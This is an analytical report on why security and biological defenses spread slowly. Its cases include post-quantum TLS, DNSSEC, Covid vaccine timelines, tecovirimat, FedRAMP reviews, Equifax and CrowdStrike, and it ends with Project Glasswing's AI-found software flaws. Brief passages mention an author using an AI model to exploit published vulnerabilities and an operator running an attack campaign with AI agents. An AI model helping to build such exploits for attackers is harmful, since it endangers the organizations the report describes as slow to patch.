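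In October 2022, Cloudflare turned on support across its network for a post-quantum method of agreeing on encryption keys, but a connection could use it only if the visitor's browser supported it too (Cloudflare, *2025 Year in Review*, 2025). Browser makers then began to enable it by default. The method's share of human traffic was 29 percent at the start of 2025 (InfoQ, 2025) and passed half in late October (Cloudflare, 2025). An iPhone software update caused immediate jumps in some regions. By December 2026 the share was 73 percent (GeekRadar, *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next*, 2026).

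This change reached half of human traffic in three years, compared with roughly two decades for HTTPS. But HTTPS needed millions of site owners to act, while a few browser makers and network companies could make this change for everyone else.

Progress is slower where site operators have to upgrade their own servers. When someone visits a site on Cloudflare's network, Cloudflare often makes a second connection to the site's own server. Cloudflare (2026) found that the share of those servers that could use the new method rose from less than 1 percent at the start of 2025 to about 10 percent just over a year later, probably partly because common encryption software had started to enable it by default. By September 2026 the share was about 15 percent, compared with roughly 70 percent of browser traffic. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) warns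 against subtracting one figure from the other, because the first counts servers and the second counts traffic.

The certificates that prove a site's identity still use the older mathematics. In December 2026, Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for a complete switch to post-quantum cryptography from 2029 to 2027 because AI-accelerated research had made the switch more urgent. US security agencies said that month that recent AI advances didn't pose an immediate, widespread threat to the encryption in use. Even so, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on December 3, gave some websites a little over three months, until March 15, 2027, to replace their certificates. The deadline applies to sites with a certificate authority in the chain that uses an older type of key called P-256. Visitors to sites that miss it will see a full-page warning. This is only a partial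 step, because the replacement certificates don't have to be post-quantum. Here, AI progress seems to be speeding up adoption by making the threat more pressing, without improving the defense itself.

### DNSSEC, and what the successes leave out

When someone types a web address, the computer asks the domain name system where to find the site. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the answers so a forger can't send the computer to the wrong place. The system's central operators began signing its top level in 2010, and the software has supported DNSSEC for years, but TechnologyChecker still cites it as a protocol that many server operators have been slow to deploy.

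Dutch public bodies agreed to adopt DNSSEC by the end of 2017. Years after that date, SIDN still expected a law to require it. The Netherlands also set a target of HTTPS on all government sites by the end of 2018, then made HTTPS mandatory in 2023 after progress stalled. The agreed targets weren't enough, perhaps because missing them had few consequences.

These histories support part of the argument that slow adoption limits defense. In 2005, stronger encryption would have done almost nothing for the many sites that used none. But adoption sped up when certificates became free, when browser makers changed their defaults, and when someone with the power to enforce a rule set a deadline. People who assume that a new defense normally takes twenty years to spread, as HTTPS did, will underestimate how much protection could be lost if AI is delayed, at least where one of these changes is likely.

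Better technology, as well as institutions, helped HTTPS finally spread. Let's Encrypt's software automated tedious work that site owners had done by hand, although it didn't improve the encryption itself.

It would be wrong to expect every defense to spread the way HTTPS and GitHub's two-factor requirement did. People study those two largely because they worked. Both depended on a few companies that could change what millions of others did, and many defenses have no such company behind them. A hospital's old scanners, for example, don't all connect through one browser. DNSSEC is a useful counterexample, but an early failure to spread doesn't reliably predict a lasting one. In 2014, after about twenty years, HTTPS still carried fewer than 30 percent of Firefox page loads and might have looked stalled too.

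## How long have vaccines and other biological defenses taken to reach use?

Vaccines commonly take ten years or more to get from the laboratory into general use, but the first Covid-19 vaccines took eleven months. Tecovirimat, a drug the US government bought in case smallpox returned, took sixteen years. In both cases scientists had a promising molecule early, and most of the remaining time went into testing it, learning to mass-produce it and getting permission to use it.

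This seems to support the view that slow adoption limits defense more than capability does. But a drug trial can show that the drug doesn't work, whereas an administrator learns nothing by waiting for a maintenance window.

### The usual order, and a shortcut for emergencies

Human trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 typically involves fewer than 100 healthy volunteers, phase 2 up to a few hundred people, and phase 3 often thousands. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the results and the manufacturing process.

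Companies usually finish one stage of development before they pay for the next. Two of them told GAO, the US Congress's auditor, that they do this partly to limit financial risk (*Operation Warp Speed*, 2021). The later stages are the most expensive, and each stage helps show whether the next is likely to succeed.

In a declared emergency, FDA can temporarily allow people to use a product it hasn't approved. The company must show that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. FDA asked for more from the Covid vaccines, including clear and compelling results from phase 3 trials. But it authorized the first two after researchers had monitored volunteers for a median of about two months, while an ordinary application typically includes at least six months of safety data. FDA reasoned that most side effects appear within about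 six weeks.

### Eleven months to a Covid vaccine

An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that cells use to make one viral protein, which the immune system learns to recognize. Researchers can design such a vaccine from the virus's genetic sequence, without growing the virus. China shared the sequence of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020, and by January 13 Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had finalized their vaccine design. Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020) reports that the first volunteer received a dose 63 days later.

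The table follows Moderna's vaccine up to its emergency authorization on December 18. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine received its authorization a week earlier.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | January 11 to 13 | 2 |
| Make and check the first batch | January 13 to February 24 | 42 |
| Deliver it and start phase 1 | February 24 to March 16 | 21 |
| Run early trials and prepare for phase 3 | March 16 to July 27 | 133 |
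| Run phase 3 until the first result | July 27 to November 16 | 112 |
| Collect more safety data and get authorization | November 16 to December 18 | 32 |
| Total | | 342 |

Design took less than 1 percent of the time. An AI model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved a weekend.

Phase 3 was slow because the researchers had to wait for participants to catch Covid. About 30,000 people received either the vaccine or a placebo. By the first analysis, 95 had caught Covid, 90 in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented roughly 1 − 5/90, or 94 percent, of cases. The review *A Scoping Insight on Potential Prophylactics, Vaccines and Therapeutic Weaponry* gives the published figure as 94.5 percent. The infections accumulated quickly because the virus was spreading fast. If it had been spreading more slowly, the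 same trial would have taken longer.

Design still matters. The two days of design work followed years of research on related coronaviruses and on mRNA, and every company in the US program told GAO that earlier experience with its type of vaccine had helped. For other diseases, design has been the main obstacle. Attempts to make a vaccine against RSV, a common lung infection, failed for decades. In 2013 researchers worked out the shape the virus's surface protein has before the virus fuses with a cell, and the first vaccines based on that shape were approved in 2023. There is still no HIV vaccine. Stronger AI could matter a great deal for diseases like these, even if trials took as long as they do now.

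A later Covid vaccine design could have led to many more deaths. Most of the stages in the table were fixed lags, so if the design had arrived two months later, authorization would probably have come about two months later too. In January 2021, Covid was killing about 3,000 Americans a day.

### What Operation Warp Speed paid for

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020, and had committed about $13 billion to it by the end of the year. The program supported six vaccines that used three technologies, so that one technology could fail without ending the effort. BARDA, the federal agency that funds medical countermeasures, had already awarded Moderna up to $483 million in April. Pfizer paid for its own development but had a large advance order from the government.

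Much of the money let companies build up production while trials were still running. If a vaccine had failed, its doses would have been worthless, and in some cases the government took on that risk. Companies would not normally risk so much on an unproven product.

The companies also overlapped the trials. One told GAO that it spent three weeks reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, instead of the usual six months. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before finishing phase 1. At least half of the six companies began human trials before completing some of the animal studies, often relying on results from earlier vaccines of the same type. One company had more than ten earlier animal safety studies to draw on. All six still collected initial safety data from a small group before enrolling thousands of people.

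To save time, one company skipped the search for the lowest effective dose and accepted that it might give people more vaccine than they needed. When vaccine is scarce, larger doses can mean fewer people get vaccinated.

Manufacturing then limited how many people could benefit. Warp Speed's goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Companies had released 63.7 million by the end of that month. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. Too few plants could fill sterile vials, and there were too few trained staff. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions, and the program asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people for quality control. Money could ease these limits on the rate of production, unlike the wait for infections in phase 3 trials.

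### From the first doses to wide coverage

The United States gave its first COVID-19 shots on December 14, 2020, and had fully vaccinated half its population by early August 2021. Developing the vaccine took eleven months, and it took almost eight more to fully vaccinate half the people in one rich country.

Poor countries waited much longer than rich ones for Covid-19 vaccines. At the end of 2021, roughly three quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. The low-income share reached about a third in 2023. Rich countries had ordered much of the early supply before the trials ended. Covax, the international program for sharing vaccines, depended heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India held back exports in the spring of 2021 during a severe wave of infections. When supplies improved, many vaccination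 campaigns still lacked staff or cold storage, or faced low demand.

Design affected some of these later steps. Pfizer's vaccine originally needed storage between −80 and −60°C and lasted only five days in an ordinary refrigerator. Janssen's lasted at least three months in a refrigerator and needed only one dose, which made it much easier to use in a rural clinic. A better design can speed up adoption, but people also have to accept the vaccine, as China's experience with its elderly population shows.

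### A drug for a disease that nobody has

Smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, may legally keep the virus. The US government worried that someone might hold secret stocks or could build the virus from scratch. Routine vaccination had ended in the early 1970s, so most people would have no protection.

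The search for a smallpox drug began in early 2002. *The development and approval of tecoviromat (TPOXX®), the first antiviral against smallpox* (Merchlinsky, Albright and colleagues) describes how researchers tested more than 300,000 compounds against two safer relatives of the virus. One group of chemicals stood out and led to tecovirimat. The drug keeps new viruses from getting the outer wrapping they need to spread efficiently to other cells, which gives the immune system time to respond, though the virus can still multiply inside a cell.

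No ordinary trial could show whether the drug cured smallpox, because there were no patients and deliberately infecting volunteers would be unethical. FDA's Animal Rule, published on May 31, 2002, covers such cases. It lets the agency approve a product when animal studies show that it is reasonably likely to benefit people, according to FDA's *Animal Rule Information*. Researchers have to understand how the disease does harm and how the drug prevents it. The animal studies must measure an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival, and must allow researchers to work out a human dose. The company still has to test safety in people.

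Finding suitable animals took years. Smallpox naturally infects only humans, and monkeys rarely became ill from it. A huge dose injected into the monkeys' veins killed fewer than half of them. Ten times that dose killed them all, but with rare forms of the disease that did not look like ordinary smallpox. In December 2011 an FDA advisory committee agreed that researchers could use related viruses instead, preferably in more than one species. Monkeys with mpox (then called monkeypox) and rabbits with rabbitpox became the main evidence. In the rabbit studies, every animal on placebo became so ill that the researchers had to put it down, and nearly every treated animal survived.

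SIGA Technologies then gave the drug to 359 healthy adults to check its safety. The FDA cautiously based the dose on the species that needed the most drug. The lowest drug levels in the volunteers' blood between doses were four to eight times those in successfully treated monkeys.

The US government bought the smallpox drug before its development was finished. HHS's *BARDA supports first Project BioShield contract for smallpox drug* (2011) announced a $433 million contract that May, covering the remaining development and 1.7 million courses of treatment. Critics thought the purchase was premature. KEI's *How the US government subsidized Ron Perelman's smallpox drug* quotes a *Los Angeles Times* report that officials had pushed it "despite uncertainty over whether it is needed or will work."

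The first doses entered the national stockpile in early 2013, after FDA had received enough data for the drug to be usable in an emergency. SIGA had delivered two million courses by September 2017, and FDA approved the drug on July 13, 2018. Approval came sixteen years after the search began, but the country had some emergency protection after eleven. Approval dates therefore overstate the wait for a product like this.

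### What the mpox trials found

When mpox spread around the world in 2022, researchers could finally test tecovirimat, a smallpox drug, in people with a closely related disease. Four randomized, placebo-controlled trials found no benefit.

The PALM007 trial tested tecovirimat against mpox in 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to a summary by Epocrates, skin lesions took a median of seven days to heal with the drug and eight with placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mortality was similar in both groups. Overall, 1.7 percent of the patients died, compared with 4.6 percent of reported cases in the country in 2023, so without a placebo group, doctors might well have credited the drug with preventing more than half of the deaths. The US National Institutes of Health concluded that hospital care could improve survival (*The antiviral tecovirimat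 is safe but did not improve clade I mpox*, republished by EATG, 2024). That is likely, though people who join trials may also differ from other patients.

On March 26, 2026, the European Medicines Agency recommended that doctors stop using tecovirimat for mpox. The agency left the drug's smallpox approval in place because the diseases differ and doctors might use the drug under different conditions.

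Late treatment may explain why the drug failed in the mpox trials. EMA reports that in the monkey studies, 83 percent of animals survived when treatment began four days after infection, 50 percent when it began six days after, and none without treatment. Patients in the mpox trials started treatment an average of six to nine days after their symptoms appeared, and so even longer after infection.

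Rössler, Aid and colleagues (2026), in *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques*, tested whether late treatment could explain the trials' results. They treated three groups of monkeys, starting 2, 5 or 9 days after infection, and left a fourth untreated, using 32 animals in all. Treatment from day 2 prevented most lesions, treatment from day 5 reduced them, and treatment from day 9 had little effect. The drug didn't make lesions heal sooner in any group, so healing time may have been a poor choice for the trials' main measure. But the trials also found no improvement in pain or in how fast the virus cleared, which makes late treatment the more convincing explanation. SIGA paid for the monkey study and its staff helped to design it, and the people counting lesions knew which animals had received the drug.

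If late treatment is the explanation, the government needs a different plan for using the stockpile. In 2011 HHS described tecovirimat as a treatment for people who already had smallpox symptoms. It may work best in people who have been exposed but aren't yet ill, or who have only just become ill. Health workers would then have to trace contacts and give out the pills within days. The government could get the drug to any state within 12 hours, but it would also need to know who should take it, which nobody could have learned from a faster approval.

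Trials have also separated good vaccines from bad ones with similar designs. CureVac's Covid vaccine, like Moderna's, used mRNA to make the coronavirus's spike protein, but it was only 48 percent effective in its phase 3 trial in 2021. Calling all of this testing a bottleneck is therefore a little misleading. Skipping it would have brought some products into use sooner, but people would have taken some of them wrongly believing they worked well.

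Some of the delay around trials produces no knowledge. The commentary *Mpox* criticizes how long it takes to get a finished study plan through regulators. Its example is MOSAIC, a study that recorded what happened to mpox patients without changing their treatment. Britain and Switzerland treated it as an observational study, but the European Union put it through the review process for clinical trials. Evidence also doesn't always determine approval. Li, Pan and Zhang (2025) report in *Tecovirimat* that Japan approved the drug for mpox as well as smallpox in 2024, the same year two of the trials failed.

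### Defenses that need no drug approval

Biological defenses that don't need trials on patients have often spread slowly too. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Several large suppliers agreed on a common screening procedure in 2009, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. The suppliers in the industry's screening group estimate that they have about 80 percent of the market, so a buyer with bad intentions can still try suppliers outside the group.

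The basic screening technology was ready, but suppliers had little incentive to use it. Screening costs money, and a false alarm takes an expert's time and annoys a legitimate customer. The benefit goes to the public, while a competitor that doesn't screen can be cheaper and faster. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 called for a revised policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one.

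Cleaner indoor air has an even longer history. In the late 1930s, researchers installed ultraviolet lamps in schools near Philadelphia and reported less measles, but few schools followed. Ventilation and filters also remove airborne viruses, whichever virus is spreading. ASHRAE, the American society that writes ventilation standards, didn't publish one specifically for controlling airborne infection until 2023, and building owners don't have to follow it unless a local code or a contract requires it. Owners pay for the equipment and electricity, while the people inside get most of the benefit. Measuring how many infections a system prevents is also hard, since people catch viruses in many other places. More evidence might persuade some owners, so missing knowledge also causes part of the delay.

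### A vaccine in 100 days?

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. As of 2026, no vaccine against a newly discovered virus appears to have come close to that target. Moderna's phase 3 COVID-19 vaccine trial alone took 112 days to produce a result. To meet the target, researchers would have to do much of the work before an outbreak, by testing prototype vaccines for families of viruses and keeping trial sites and factories ready. Regulators would probably also have to authorize a vaccine on less evidence at first.

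Preparation can shorten the time it takes to start a vaccine trial. In early 2025, Uganda began testing a vaccine against Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, four days after declaring an outbreak, because doses of an experimental vaccine were already in the country. The outbreak ended that April after about a dozen confirmed cases, far too few to measure how well the vaccine worked. Support for this kind of preparation has weakened in the United States, where HHS began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million in August 2025.

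AI has so far contributed little to finished countermeasures. No vaccine or drug designed by a modern AI model against an epidemic threat appears to have reached approval or the last stage of trials. However, in June 2022 South Korea approved SKYCovione, a Covid vaccine built on a protein particle that University of Washington researchers had designed using older computer methods. The approval came a year and a half after the first mRNA vaccines.

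In February 2020, the company BenevolentAI used its AI software to search for approved medicines that might help Covid patients, and suggested the arthritis pill baricitinib. Doctors already knew a lot about the pill's safety, and its maker was producing it, but it still needed a trial to show that it helped. In a trial of about 1,000 hospital patients, adding baricitinib to another drug cut the median recovery time from eight days to seven. The FDA authorized the combination that November, nine months after the suggestion. Many doctors had also thought in spring 2020 that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine might work against Covid, but large trials found that it didn't help hospital patients.

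## Why do organizations adopt defenses slowly?

DNA suppliers and building owners have to pay for protection that mostly benefits other people, and many organizations face the same problem with computer security. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore argue that bad incentives cause at least as many security failures as bad design does, and that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them isn't the one who suffers from a failure.

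Anderson and Moore give an example from banking. When an American customer disputed a card transaction, the bank had to give a refund unless it could show that the customer was trying to cheat. British banks generally got away with saying that their cash machines were secure, so the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore think British bank staff became careless because they knew that nobody would take complaints seriously. A comparison of two countries can't rule out other causes, but it suggests that a large security budget isn't enough to prevent fraud.

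A company may sensibly turn down a defense whose benefit to society far exceeds its cost. Suppose a security program costs $300,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 10 to 5 percent. A breach would cost the company $4 million and its customers $16 million. The program would save the company an average of $200,000 a year (0.05 × $4 million), which is less than it costs, but it would save the company and its customers together an average of $1 million a year.

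Some defenses also do little for the first organizations that adopt them. Signing a site's address records with DNSSEC, for example, helps only if other people's systems check the signatures. If everyone waits for others to go first, the defense never spreads. SSH, a secure way to log in to a distant computer, avoided this problem because a single company could use it on its own machines and benefit at once. A patch also helps an organization that installs it alone, so waiting for others probably explains little of the delay in patching.

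### Buyers can't tell which products are secure

Anderson and Moore compare software to used cars, using a model by the economist George Akerlof. A town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who might get either kind would pay about $1,500. But nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars stay on the market and the price falls to about $1,000. Software buyers can't tell how secure a product is either, and often the seller doesn't know. So a company that spends heavily on security can't easily charge more for it, while customers do reward new features and an early release.

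The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covered 2,112 businesses, found that only 22 percent considered security to a large extent when buying software. Another 38 percent said that security wasn't a major concern and that they bought from established companies. Buying from established companies is a reasonable shortcut for a small firm without a security expert, but it makes customers harder to find for a new company with a better defense.

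Certificates don't always show that a website is safe. Anderson and Moore cite research in which about 3 percent of websites were malicious, compared with about 8 percent of those that held a certificate from one large vendor. Dubious sites had more reason than honest ones to buy a certificate.

### How the US government approves cloud services

Large buyers can have experts examine a product before they buy it, which gives them better information but takes time. FedRAMP is the US government's program for checking the security of cloud services (software and storage that run on a provider's computers). Agencies used to vet each service separately, and the government created FedRAMP in 2011 so they could share one review.

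Under the traditional process, a company has to find an agency to sponsor it and hire an outside firm to test its service against federal standards. The agency then evaluates the service itself and decides whether to accept the risks. Finally, FedRAMP reviews the file and gives final authorization. According to FedRAMP (2025), in October 2024, at the start of fiscal 2025, companies could expect this to take two to three years if they could find a sponsor. Nearly 90 services were waiting for authorization, and FedRAMP planned to finish only 50 that fiscal year.

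The final stage then became much faster. FedRAMP reported a typical review time of under five weeks in July 2025 and under 30 days by September. GSA (2025), which runs the program, said that the 114 authorizations completed by July were more than double the total for fiscal 2024.

| Final FedRAMP stage | Before the reforms | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to authorization | More than a year, at times nearly two | Under 30 days (September 2025) |
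| Services waiting | Nearly 90 | Fewer than 15 (July 2025) |
| Authorizations per fiscal year | Fewer than 57 (2024) | 144 (2025) |

FedRAMP's authorizations doubled in a year, probably mostly because of two management decisions. FedRAMP moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog, and its reviewers stopped trying to eliminate every risk and instead checked that agencies had the information to judge the risks themselves. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) links the increase to FedRAMP 20x, a new process built around automated checks, but 131 of the 144 authorizations went through the older process. FedRAMP was also shrinking at the time. MeriTalk's *Waterman Teases New FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service for 2026* reports that it had 28 employees in September 2025, after losing more than 50 that fiscal year.

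The 30 days cover only FedRAMP's own review, so a company still needs time for the earlier steps. A faster review may also be a weaker one. In a ProPublica investigation published in March 2026, former FedRAMP workers said the program is now little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that it has strengthened oversight. Comparing later breaches at services that FedRAMP approved before and after the change would be a better test of whether reviews have weakened, since review times can't show that.

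Slow reviews didn't guarantee safety. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP spent nearly five years reviewing GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the system encrypted data as it moved between servers, but never got the detail they wanted, even for email. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. FedRAMP approved the product in late 2024, largely because agencies were already using it. The Justice Department had deployed it in 2020, before FedRAMP's review began.

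Approval times can overstate how long agencies wait to use a product. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that some agencies used services that FedRAMP hadn't authorized. But approval can delay improvements to a service that agencies already have. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, said in 2023 that reviews of significant changes took 4 to 12 months. FedRAMP has since begun to let companies make such changes by notifying agencies instead of waiting for permission.

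### Yearly budgets and too few specialists

US agencies prepare their budget requests more than a year before the money arrives. If a useful defense appears in the meantime, an agency has to take money from something else or wait for the next budget. A late budget can also stop work. FedRAMP planned to start the second trial of its automated process in October 2025, but the longest lapse in government funding on record delayed the trial until November. It ended in March 2026, and the new process left the pilot stage that June.

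Private companies have tight budgets too. Someone at a small health and social care business told the British survey's interviewers that the company couldn't just find £18,000 for new computers.

Skilled people are often harder to find than money. FedRAMP called its ability to hire and keep qualified staff its biggest risk, and a federal hiring freeze made this worse. Many small firms have no security specialist. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, only 3 percent of businesses with fewer than ten employees had someone in an IT job looking after security. In businesses with 10 to 49 employees, a general office manager was most often responsible for it. External security providers partly fill the gap. They were used by 44 percent of businesses with fewer than ten employees and 64 percent of those with 10 to 49.

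### The organizations that trail

Many of these problems occur together in the trailing-edge organizations that Murphy and Stone describe. Their examples range from small health care and education providers to Equifax, a credit reporting company with its own security executive and regular audits.

In March 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications, announced a serious vulnerability. The Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax, which sent the warning around the company and patched its systems within days, but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed at the end of July. An internal audit years earlier had recommended automated patching and an accurate list of the company's computers and software, but Equifax still relied on employees to know which programs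 ran where.

Murphy and Stone give two main reasons why organizations adopt defenses slowly. Some don't expect an attack, or expect one to do little harm. Others know the risk but can't act on it, because they have too few people or because their departments hinder each other. At Equifax, separate executives ran security and IT, and their teams communicated badly.

Murphy and Stone think that many such organizations have escaped attack only because skilled attackers are scarce. An attacker looking for profit will attack if *p* × *V* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the payoff and *c* is the cost of the attack. An attack with a 5 percent chance of earning $20,000 has an expected payoff of $1,000, which justifies spending $50 on computing but not $5,000 on a skilled person's time. Murphy and Stone infer that AI will expose many organizations that used to be unprofitable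 to attack. They also expect AI to let less skilled people attack, make attackers harder to identify, and turn published patches into exploits faster.

The evidence for these claims varies in strength. Surveys measure weak security practices, and investigators documented the Equifax failure in detail. One author also used an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to exploit several serious published vulnerabilities within hours. But the claim that companies neglect security because they don't expect an attack is inferred from how little they do. The British survey complicates that inference a little, because 72 percent of businesses said security was a high priority for senior managers, though only 34 percent had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. The 72 percent figure is weak evidence of concern, since a business can call security a priority without acting on it, and in small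 firms the person answering was often a senior manager.

In August 2025, Murphy and Stone predicted a rise in attacks. The print-server campaign that one operator ran with AI agents a year later is the kind of attack they expected, but a single campaign doesn't show how fast the total is growing.

### When waiting makes an update safer

Some caution about updates is justified. CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches Windows computers for signs of attack, and the company regularly sends it small files describing what to look for. On July 19, 2024, one of these files made Falcon try to read past the end of a list, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that by then the file had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of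 all Windows machines, and disrupted hospitals and airlines.

More time alone wouldn't have prevented the outage. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the underlying mistake had been in the software since February. Tests and several earlier files didn't expose the mistake because they accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never had to read that item. CrowdStrike has since added tests for each item. It also now sends new files to a small group of computers and watches for problems before sending them to more. Customers have more control over when they receive the files.

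CrowdStrike might have prevented most of the crashes by releasing the file to one group of computers at a time, with a short wait between groups. If it had sent the file to 1 percent of the affected computers and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have gone down instead of 8.5 million. A short wait would miss faults that take longer to appear, such as one that affects only a program a company runs at the end of each month. The outage supports testing and gradual release, but it does little to justify leaving a patch uninstalled for months.

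Other delays add no safety, such as the time a warning sits unread. FedRAMP (2026) found that some cloud providers missed notices about a CISA emergency order because they maintained their inboxes poorly. Since January 2026, it has required every listed provider to maintain an inbox for urgent security messages, and it tests these inboxes. In the July test, 99 percent answered and 10 services failed. Providers that failed had until August 4 to send FedRAMP a plan for fixing the problem or lose their certification. A provider that answers a test message may still be slow to act on a real warning.

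Some delays add no safety because they are only time spent in a queue. Nearly 90 cloud services waited for FedRAMP review, and for most of that time nobody was examining them. Verizon found that organizations took a median of 43 days to fix known exploited vulnerabilities, but that figure includes both useful testing and this kind of delay, so we can't tell from it how much time organizations could safely save.

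### What money, rules and tools could change

More money would help most where an organization knows what to do but can't afford it. It could pay for a replacement for an old hospital server, spare machines for testing patches, or an outside security firm. Money helps more slowly when specialists are scarce. Murphy and Stone warn that there may not be enough qualified people if many organizations start hiring after a wave of attacks.

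Changing the rules could make companies bear more of the harm they cause, or remove approvals that add little safety. Such changes can work quickly, as the inbox requirement and FedRAMP's shorter reviews show. Requiring sellers to disclose more about security could also help buyers, although the certified websites show that a badly designed scheme can mislead people. Governments could partly address the problem of yearly budgets by setting aside money for urgent defenses before they know which ones they will need.

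Better tools could find forgotten machines, test patches against an organization's own programs, and stop an update when the first computers fail, though whether advanced AI can do this work well is a separate question. Tools that only write patches faster would be less help to organizations that adopt defenses slowly. Murphy and Stone cite Google's Project Zero, which says that software makers fixed 96.9 percent of the flaws it reported within its deadline, including extensions. That figure predates the strongest vulnerability-finding models, and a surge in reports could make patch writing a bottleneck.

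Most organizations need more than one of these changes. A tool that listed every program on Equifax's network might have prevented the breach there, but the company's auditors had recommended one years earlier, and nobody had made sure the company installed it.

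## What happened when some defenders got a much stronger model in 2026?

In April 2026, a small group of organizations began searching software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model that almost nobody else could use. Anthropic called the program Project Glasswing. Within weeks, these defenders could find many more flaws, but checking reports, writing patches and installing them still depended largely on the same people as before. If those later steps limit defense, finding many more flaws should have led to few extra fixes.

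### Who got the model, and who didn't

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic itself: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own and open-source code for flaws or running test attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source groups. IBM joined in May. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

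Independent researchers, who look for flaws in other companies' software and often earn rewards for reporting them, got no access. Chinese and Russian firms couldn't join at any stage, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Those left out had much weaker tools. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) cites a US government test in which models try to write working exploits. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4.

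### Few patches for open-source software

Anthropic itself used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. Its May 22 progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), counted 23,019 candidate flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these serious flaws and confirmed 1,587 as real. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

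Several maintainers told Anthropic they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design patches. Anthropic concluded that the limit on software security was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them.

Anthropic also gave two reasons why 75 patches was too low a count to judge by: most of the usual 90-day disclosure period still lay ahead, and it was probably missing some patches because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. It said a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, but that average presumably covers only the flaws already patched, not the other 455.

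Later figures let us test the first of these caveats. The table compares the May dashboard, as quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), with the version Anthropic (2026) published on November 2. Both columns cover flaws of every severity.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
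| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by May 22, which gave maintainers more than five months to fix them by November. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, they fixed only 39 percent of them. Anthropic has since removed some duplicates from its totals, so the true maximum may be a little higher. By contrast, software makers fix nearly all the flaws that Project Zero reports, though it reports far fewer and mostly to large companies. So a lack of time alone doesn't explain the low number of patches, although unannounced fixes might explain some of it.

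Maintainers also patched at a fairly constant rate. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 421 patches on the dashboard around the end of August. That works out to about 24 patches a week from May to August and about 21 a week from then until November, even though total reports more than tripled between May and November. If each fix took a set time, patches should have risen with reports after a delay. The flat rate looks more like a limit on how many fixes maintainers can make each week, though hundreds of separate projects don't share one queue, and some maintainers may be ignoring their reports. By November, maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports.

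Most candidate vulnerabilities hadn't reached a maintainer. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376, and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers without that review, which left about 28,000 that nobody outside the company had examined. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as still "bottlenecked" on the people who validate findings. So the longest queue was at Anthropic and its contractors, before findings reached maintainers.

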